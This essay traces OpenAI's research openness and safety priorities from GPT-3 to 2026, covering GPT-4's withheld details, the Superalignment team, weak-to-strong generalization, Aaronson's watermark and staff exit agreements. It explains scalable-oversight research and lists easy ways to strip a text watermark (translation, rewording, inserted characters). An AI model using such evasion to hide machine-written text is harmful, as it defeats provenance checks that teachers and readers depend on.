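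The API did give OpenAI more control over misuse. GPT-2's staged release had slowed access, but after November 2019 OpenAI could do nothing about someone misusing the weights, whereas it could act against misuse of an API. However, the API protected OpenAI's revenue and public safety equally well, so outsiders can infer little from the choice about which mattered more to the company.

On 22 September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The Verge later described Microsoft's licences as exclusive. Other customers could still use GPT-3 through the API, so the exclusivity applied to the underlying technology, which only Microsoft could build into its software.

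### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to businesses through the API. The accompanying document, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), contains one short passage on how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer, the type of neural network also behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token on a mixture of public and licensed data, then refined it with RLHF. The company gave no further details about:

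- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the amount of computing power used in training
- how it assembled the dataset
- the training method

The GPT-4 report's list of withheld details ends with "or similar", which leaves it open-ended. OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and did not rank them. It planned to share further details with some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

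| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Architecture | Transformer, with code | Transformer, with layers and widths listed | Transformer; the rest withheld |
| Hardware | Not in the launch post | Nvidia V100 chips | Withheld |
| Training compute | Not in the launch post | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Source described, part released | Five sources, with sizes and shares | "Public" and "licensed"; the rest withheld |
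| Training method | Described in a paper | Described, with settings | Named in outline; the rest withheld |
| Weights | Smallest version at first, all by November 2019 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Public access | Download | API | ChatGPT subscription and API |
| Safety material | Studies of misuse, detection and bias | About five pages on misuse, bias and energy use | A long system card and a chapter on risks |
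| Reasons for withholding | Misuse | Revenue, control of misuse and one other | Competition and safety |

One part of the report shows how carefully OpenAI drew the line. Before training finished, its engineers predicted how well GPT-4 would do at its basic task of guessing the next token. They measured this by the model's loss, a score for its errors, and fitted a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

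Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss, and c is the part of the loss that more computing power cannot remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. A similar method, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, predicted how many programming problems in a set it would solve, though the engineers left out the hardest ones.

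OpenAI said that forecasting what a model will be able to do is important for safety because it lets developers prepare, and it hoped other companies would adopt the practice. But its chart shows computing power only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction worked but not how much computing power OpenAI used.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) noted that the GPT-4 technical report lacked almost all the details needed to understand the model. It used the chart and older scaling laws to guess that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters and was trained on about 28 trillion tokens. The largest training set anyone had reported until then held 1.4 trillion tokens. The guess depended on several assumptions, such as that losses on code and on ordinary language are comparable, and readers of the report can't check it. OpenAI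 had published the corresponding figures for GPT-3 in a table.

### Sutskever's reasons

Sutskever, by then chief scientist, explained the decision in two interviews that week. He told Vincent of The Verge, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many others wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but that this would change as models became capable of serious harm.

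Sutskever ranked his reasons the same way when he spoke to Fortune. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported that the secrecy was primarily meant to stop commercial rivals from quickly copying the model, and that Sutskever expected safety to justify it later. According to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he acknowledged at Stanford University in April that open-source AI prevents a few builders from gaining too much power, but thought it would be irresponsible to release powerful future models this way. He said that current models were not yet that capable.

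OpenAI's technical report gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, without ranking them. This is consistent with its chief scientist's statement that competition mattered more in March 2023. The Charter does not list competition as a reason to publish less. OpenAI therefore withheld the details mainly for commercial reasons, though safety might have justified withholding details of later models.

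Sutskever's best-known remark is less informative than it sounds. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," and added that if AGI is going to be enormously powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it. But he had held that view since at least January 2016, when he defended sharing in an email to Musk only as a temporary help to recruitment. It is strange that he called sharing a mistake after it had served that purpose. His answer was also about releasing AI systems, while the question was about sharing research. A company can publish a model's size or the origin of its data without releasing the model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

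He also predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But in early 2025, months before OpenAI again released models with open weights, Altman admitted that he had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*).

### What outsiders could not check

Many people in the field criticized the secrecy, and some argued that it also made safeguards harder to develop. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a company that makes tools for exploring large datasets, told Vincent that users need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail. He wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI, as a business, had every right to keep its secrets, but asked how "ethical researchers" were supposed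 to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

Sutskever conceded to Vincent that there was merit in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, and that more would be learned if more people studied them. But he said OpenAI already gave certain academic and research institutions access to its systems.

Researchers with access to a model can do a lot of useful work. By sending it questions, they can measure how often it gives dangerous advice, look for tricks that get past its refusals, and compare it with its predecessor. Most published tests of language models need nothing more. But access doesn't answer Schmidt's objection, which was about the training data. For example, OpenAI checked whether any of the questions in GPT-4's exams had appeared in its training data, found that a minority had, and reported the lower of its scores with and without them. It also found that parts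 of BIG-bench, a well-known collection of tests, had been included in the training data by accident, and left those results out. These checks were careful, but only OpenAI could do them. Experts wondered, as Kahn reported, whether the exam scores were less impressive than they looked, but had no way to find out.

Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was hiding the sources of its data for fear of copyright claims. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and that the company kept it private for the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked if OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought the company had good reasons for withholding details, but did not want individual companies to make such decisions. She called for independent third parties to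 examine the risks of particular models.

### Safety tests in the open

Alongside GPT-4, OpenAI published a system card describing the model's known risks and what the company had done about them. It covers bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons, among other subjects. More than 50 specialists had tried to make the model misbehave, including experts on biological risks and on the long-term risks of AI, who helped to look for signs that it might seek power. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to forbidden requests, and it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test, down from 6.48%. OpenAI admitted that people could still get round the safeguards.

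The GPT-4 technical report even explained one of OpenAI's safety methods. After RLHF, early versions of GPT-4 sometimes helped with crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests, such as a question about where to buy cheap cigarettes. So OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade the answers of the model being trained. The grader received an answer, often with the request that led to it, and a set of rules written by people. It then sorted the answer into a category, such as a plain refusal, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content, or a safe and helpful reply. Training rewarded plain refusals of dangerous requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. Another developer could build a similar grader from this description.

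With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing about capabilities but continued publishing about safety, as it had forecast in its Charter. The two were still hard to separate. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months making the model both safer and easier to use, partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users. Kahn thought this supply of feedback might give OpenAI a lead that rivals would find hard to close. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind had published their work on human feedback in detail, including the cost of the labels. Six years later the technique helped make OpenAI's product competitive, and the details of its use in GPT-4 were part of the "training method" that the company withheld.

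OpenAI's secrecy hurt some kinds of outside research more than others. People who study the inner workings of neural networks need a model's weights, and OpenAI had already withheld those of its best model in 2020. In 2023, researchers trying to trace a model's faults to its data or training lost the most. Theorists lost almost nothing, because arguments about debate, amplification and eliciting latent knowledge don't depend on GPT-4's parameter count.

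## The Superalignment team and its dissolution, 2022–2024

Theorists did, however, need an employer who wanted theory, and OpenAI had settled on a different plan almost seven months before GPT-4 came out. In August 2022, *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, committed the company to an "iterative, empirical approach". Its researchers would try to align the most capable models they had and learn from what went wrong.

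OpenAI planned to continue training models on human feedback. It would also train models to help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided, such as a large codebase. Finally, it would train models to do alignment research.

The plan to have AI do alignment research took the place of open-ended theory. "Our approach to alignment research" said that there was no known solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. It proposed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. OpenAI thought this was likely to be possible "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas".

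A company that expects to manage without fundamentally new ideas has little reason to pay people to look for them. The plan is therefore good evidence for the priorities explanation, and it predates the secrecy about GPT-4. OpenAI also promised to share its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", and to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that proved useful for their work. OpenAI would decide what was safe, but nothing in the plan suggests that theory was declining because the company wanted to hide it.

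OpenAI still hoped to use debate and amplification, among other techniques, but its main direction was the related idea of recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate the output of other models. In one experiment, a model wrote critiques of its own summaries, and people who had the critiques found 50% more flaws on average.

The plan depended on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Barnes and Christiano had given a reason to doubt this in 2020, when they described obfuscated arguments, which a judge cannot tell from sound ones. *Our approach to alignment research* does not discuss such arguments.

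*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection. Leike had written in March 2022 that researchers doing empirical alignment work spend most of their time much as other machine-learning researchers do. A system that can automate alignment research may therefore also automate other machine-learning research, and speed up the progress that alignment has to keep pace with. Leike knew of the problem, but the essay calls his answer confusing.

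Leike and his co-authors listed further weaknesses themselves. They wrote that OpenAI was investing too little in robustness and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. They also wrote that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with feedback, and that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

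### InstructGPT

Experiments on large models could also improve OpenAI's products. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger that lacked this training. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten people working full time for a year.

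OpenAI offered InstructGPT through its API, and customers on average preferred it to the original model. The alignment researchers valued the API release because paying customers used the model for a wide range of real tasks, which showed where the training failed. For instance, some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original, which public tests had not revealed.

The researchers did not claim this would be enough for AGI. They pointed out that people could easily check most customers' tasks and that the models were not smarter than the people checking their work. But anyone at OpenAI who asked for computing power to improve InstructGPT could promise better safety and more sales, while a theorist could not promise either one soon.

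### A team with a four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI committed far more resources to the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. The company said it had no way of doing this and that human feedback would not be enough. It gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problem.

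The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI would then run on a very large amount of computing power to align more capable systems. First the team needed a way to train such a model on tasks that people cannot evaluate, and automated ways to search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network. To test the whole process, the researchers planned to deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their methods detected them.

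OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and advertised for machine-learning experts, whether or not they had worked on alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported posts in which Leike said that most of the existing alignment team had joined the Superalignment team.

OpenAI planned to share the results broadly and regarded the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the work. It said in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it had done so, which would be hard to do in secret.

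The announcement is best known for OpenAI's promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike remarked that this was "not a small amount", but it was a fixed quantity, so its share of OpenAI's total computing power would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it was promising 20, which would be only 5% of the total if it later had 400. OpenAI gave no timetable within the four years. It also did not promise the whole amount to the Superalignment team, because it dedicated the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute.

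In December OpenAI also offered $10 million for research outside the company through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The topics OpenAI named included interpretability, scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided) and the honesty of models. It welcomed other topics but did not name mathematical or conceptual theory.

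### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues), on 14 December 2023. No machine smarter than people exists yet, so nobody can test how people would supervise one. The team instead used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the smarter machine.

The researchers first train a small model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They then train a large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it can do.

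The large model may do the task better than the model that supervised it, even though it is trained to reproduce that model's labels, including the mistakes. It has already learned a great deal from its original training. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do.

The authors measured this with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

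PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "supervisor" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor is 60% and the ceiling is 90%. If the student is 75%, the large model has recovered 15 of the 30 missing percentage points, so its PGR is 50%. Its PGR would be zero if it scored 60%, no better than the small model, and 100% if it scored 90%, the same as after training on correct answers.

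Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The models answered yes-or-no questions from 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, and tried to find the best move in chess puzzles. They also predicted which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, which is the job of the reward model in RLHF.

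| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% where supervisor and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
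| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. The best result came from the language datasets. When the researchers changed the training to let the student keep its own answer over a label it disagreed with, the typical PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same change slightly hurt smaller students. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the method did not work on ChatGPT preferences.

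The failure with reward models matters more than the success, because OpenAI used reward models to align ChatGPT. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concludes that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. It describes its methods as proofs of concept and does not recommend using them.

They also named two ways in which the experiment might be easier than the real problem. First, future models will be very good at predicting what people say, since they learn from human writing, so they may easily copy a human supervisor's errors. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small ones, and larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often. Second, GPT-4's training text already contained examples of people doing many of these tasks well, but no text shows anyone performing at a superhuman level. Abilities absent from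 the training text may be harder to draw out.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" divides earlier alignment research into theory that faced the central problem but relied on toy examples, and experiments on current models that avoided it. Its examples of theory include debate and amplification. The paper presents weak-to-strong generalization as a way to experimentally study questions such as ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and its concern that a student may imitate its supervisor comes directly from ARC's report. Christiano's theoretical work was therefore still shaping research at OpenAI almost three years after he left, though the company was now using theory produced elsewhere.

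Researchers outside OpenAI also built on its work. In May 2024, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offered a mathematical explanation of OpenAI's results. It argued that the student model's gain over its supervisor roughly equals the amount by which the two disagree. This work was possible because OpenAI had published the experiment and released code. Outsiders could not repeat the original runs, since the ChatGPT comparisons were proprietary and GPT-4's weights were private, but they could try the method on their own models.

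### Papers after the team's end

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, but members' research kept coming out that summer. In June, Leo Gao and colleagues published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The activity inside a language model mixes many concepts together, and a sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them into features, only a few of which are active at once. Gao's group trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity.

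*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) addressed the difficulty of checking a model's code by training models, called CriticGPT, to write comments pointing out problems. When the code contained errors a language model had made in ordinary use, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, though less often when a person worked with it. The method is similar to debate, except that no opponent answers the critic.

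In July, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check, and found that people with little time could check them more accurately too. Like debate, prover-verifier games come from complexity theory.

OpenAI is unlikely to have been blocking safety papers in general, since it released these three within weeks of the team's public collapse. Two of them describe work on its own leading products, and McAleese and colleagues reported that CriticGPT had found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Leike is a co-author of that paper, although he had already resigned. Still, the researchers must have done much of this work before May, so the papers are better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to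 release finished research than of how much new research it would support.

### Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on quantum computing, was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety when Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. His best-known result there was a way to watermark text by hiding a signal in it that shows which language model produced it. Watermarking helps against cheating and deception, but it is not alignment theory because it doesn't make a model pursue what its developers intend.

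A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. Aaronson replaced the draw with one that only looks random. A secret key, together with the last few tokens, fixes a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. If the model gives a candidate the probability p, the software picks the one with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

Suppose the model gives "big" a 70% chance and "large" a 30% chance, and the key produces 0.5 for "big" and 0.8 for "large". The software raises each number to the power of one over the word's probability, which gives about 0.37 for "big" and 0.48 for "large", so it writes "large". The key produces different numbers elsewhere in the text, and over many such choices "big" still wins 70% of the time, so readers notice no difference. But the key's numbers for the chosen words are unusually high, and anyone with the key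 can check for this without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities.

A detector can give each token the score −ln(1 − r), which averages 1 in ordinary text. In watermarked text, the average rises to 1.5 where the model was evenly split between two words. Over 200 such tokens, the total would be about 300 instead of 200, while chance typically moves it by only about 14. The signal is weaker in real text because the model often has little or no choice about the next word, as after "2 + 2 =".

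This account of the watermarking scheme comes largely from Aaronson's August 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. He devised the scheme in the autumn of 2022, and Kirchner, later the lead author on prover-verifier games, built and tested it. Leadership then decided against using it, mostly because they feared customers would dislike watermarks and switch to a competitor without them.

The Wall Street Journal had reported much the same in August 2024. Its article, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, said that OpenAI had debated the project for about two years and had been able to release it for about one. One person familiar with it said, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." Willison (2024) quotes the same article as saying that a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found people worldwide in favour of a detection tool by four to one. But *OpenAI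 To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) recalls that almost 30% of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if it had a watermark.

OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), dated the same day as the Journal's article. The company called its watermarking method highly accurate but easy to defeat. A user could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask for a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatize non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write in English.

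These were real problems, and Aaronson agrees that removing such a watermark takes little effort. But a tool can be useful even if determined people can evade it, and OpenAI had released an imperfect detector for GPT-2 in 2019. The commercial fear also had some basis. The blogger Mowshowitz reports that Google, which marks its Gemini models' text in a similar way, found no difference in user feedback across 20 million responses. That shows that watermarks do not spoil the writing, but customers might still leave a company whose text others could recognize if a rival's text were unmarked.

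This case tests the two explanations more clearly than most, because OpenAI had finished the safety work and chose not to use it. OpenAI did not keep the idea secret. Aaronson gave many talks about the scheme, including one at Anthropic, and discussed it on AXRP a month after OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details. He never published a paper on it and blames himself for that. He says that by the time he sat down to write one, the field had absorbed his idea and moved on. Other researchers improved on it, Google adopted something very similar, and in 2026 Anthropic credited him when it began to mark text from its model Claude. Science lost little, but teachers who wanted to know whether ChatGPT had written an essay went without the tool for years, and competition was a major reason.

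OpenAI changed its position on 5 October 2026, when it announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would watermark text to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which also binds its competitors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reported that the rollout to ChatGPT users was limited to the EU, and that OpenAI had published a paper on its method, textGrain. The company's tests support part of its earlier caution. With 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*.

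### May 2024

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive. After the staff rebelled and Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. His formal departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned within days, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

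On 17 May Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", he wrote. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, which made the research increasingly difficult.

Four days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation based on accounts from six people who knew the team's work. They said that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets, but management routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

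Whether this broke the promise depends on how the 20% was to be calculated, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team. It might have meant equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the second schedule, OpenAI was not yet behind in May 2024. But a company that meant to deliver most of the computing power later would have had little reason to break up the team due to receive it.

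All six spoke anonymously, and they disagreed about when the trouble started. Five supported Leike's account that it had grown worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. The sixth said it had been there from the beginning. If so, the cause was the low priority OpenAI gave the work even while Sutskever was chief scientist, rather than his fall from favour.

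Neither Leike's posts, as Kahn quotes them, nor the six sources' account of the team's difficulties includes a complaint about permission to publish. According to one source, the shortage of computing power stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Those experiments never took place, so they produced no results for OpenAI to hide. But the shortage does not explain the lack of theory well, because theory needs very little computing power. OpenAI had turned to experiments in 2022, and by 2024 it was not giving the experiments enough resources either.

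OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions, but Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn understood their plan to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical approaches to making later ones safe.

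## What departing staff said about publishing and priorities, 2024–2025

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained about priorities and computing power, not censorship. Over the next year and a half, other departing staff did complain about publishing. Some said OpenAI had blocked or discouraged the publication of research, which supports the secrecy explanation. Some said their work had lost its place or standing, which better fits the priorities explanation. Many also objected to limits on what they could say after leaving. Those limits do not stop anyone from doing research, but they reduce how much outsiders can learn from the other complaints, since someone contractually bound to keep quiet can't easily report a blocked paper.

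### The exit agreements

In mid-May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed broke its terms, according to the passage of her article that Willison quotes. People who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

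Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, had already said he gave up his equity to stay free of the agreement. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, quotes the wording. Signatories promised not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke the agreement. The post estimated, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people might have signed. Its authors thought the agreement forbade almost anything that could reduce the company's value. Hilton replied that the clause in question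 was only meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships, and the authors conceded that he might be right.

On 18 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the clause that threatened to do so and said, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." A few days later Vox obtained documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. It was evidently company policy rather than one lawyer's doing, though Altman may have signed the papers without reading them closely.

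OpenAI withdrew the clauses on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported.

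The release left some people unsure what they could say. In comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee said OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but still required them to keep the agreement secret, so they had to ask the company for permission to say they were free to criticize it. The post invited anyone who was free to speak to say so publicly, which would make others' silence more noticeable.

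The most useful comments came from Beth Barnes, who had written about obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020. She had signed the agreement but said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to criticize AI companies honestly except among a few people they trusted. She mainly blamed ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person learns on the job, and a company's informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues or to stop collaborating. Many researchers also wanted outsiders to see them as neutral experts.

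If Barnes is right, OpenAI lifted the harshest restriction on former employees when it withdrew the clauses in May 2024, but left the most effective one in place. They could now say that OpenAI was careless, but still could not describe an unpublished experiment to prove it.

The agreements may also weaken some older evidence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists Christiano among the people who may have signed. He did not complain about publishing when he explained in 2021 why he had left, but this is slightly less reassuring if a contract forbade him to criticize the company. Irving reported not having signed.

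On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public does not, and that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They added that whistleblower laws did not help much because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

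They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a person's equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- freedom to raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

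OpenAI told Fox Business that it agreed with the letter on the need for a government role (*OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*).

The signatories wanted to be able to warn people about risks and did not mention blocked papers. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, although the company had dropped its equity threat twelve days earlier. That fits Barnes's view that people had other things to fear besides the clause.

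### Kokotajlo's count and the "chilling effect"

That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said nobody had organized the departures: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

The figures imply a loss of 14 people, or 47%, but they are a former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. His total depends on who counts as working on AGI safety, and it excludes the many people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. He also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. His starting figure is plausible, since Superalignment alone still had roughly 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it.

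Fortune soon repeated Kokotajlo's estimate without its qualifications. In October, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) said it had "become clear" that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. The article did not mention Kokotajlo as the source, and "safety-focused staff" is a larger group than the one he had counted.

Some of those who left had written much of OpenAI's published alignment research. Goldman listed among them Collin Burns, lead author on weak-to-strong generalization, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, lead author on prover-verifier games. Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, who had set out the company's alignment plan with Leike in 2022, had also left.

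Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to write publicly about the dangers of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in which research could be published. He believed OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences, and he saw the pressure on publishing as a result.

Such an effect would be hard to document. If researchers expect a refusal, they may drop an idea before writing a draft, and the company then has nothing to reject. An outsider also cannot tell whether someone dropped an idea out of caution or for lack of time.

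Kokotajlo gave no examples in the interview. OpenAI's lobbyists did have a motive at the time. The company was opposing SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, and a paper by its own staff on the risks of AGI could have helped the bill's supporters. Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders had just written to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith".

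He also said that people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", which is a complaint about priorities. His statements therefore support both explanations, but he did not say which problem had prevented more research.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. In the reply as Goldman quotes it, the spokesperson did not dispute the staff numbers or address publishing. Goldman also noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the concern about AGI overblown. Someone who agreed with them could accept Kokotajlo's count and still think the change was sensible.

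### The dispute over Toner's paper

Before these departures, OpenAI's chief executive had objected to a policy paper co-written by one of the company's board members. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who sat on the board from 2021 to 2023, published *Decoding Intentions* with her co-authors in October 2023. The paper covers how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable.

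The paper's argument, as summarized by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is that a promise is more credible if the person making it would lose something by breaking it, or has already given something up. For example, a company can publicly commit to testing its models or spend money in advance on testing facilities. One of the paper's three case studies covers how companies develop and release large language models.

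In the case study that caused the trouble, the paper criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that its launch may have set off, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. It praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude at first. By the paper's reasoning, a company that delays a product and gives up the income shows that it means what it says about safety.

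Altman reprimanded Toner in an email seen by the New York Times. According to Futurism, he told her that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach. Directors have duties to the organization they help govern, and a company under investigation may reasonably dislike public criticism from its own board.

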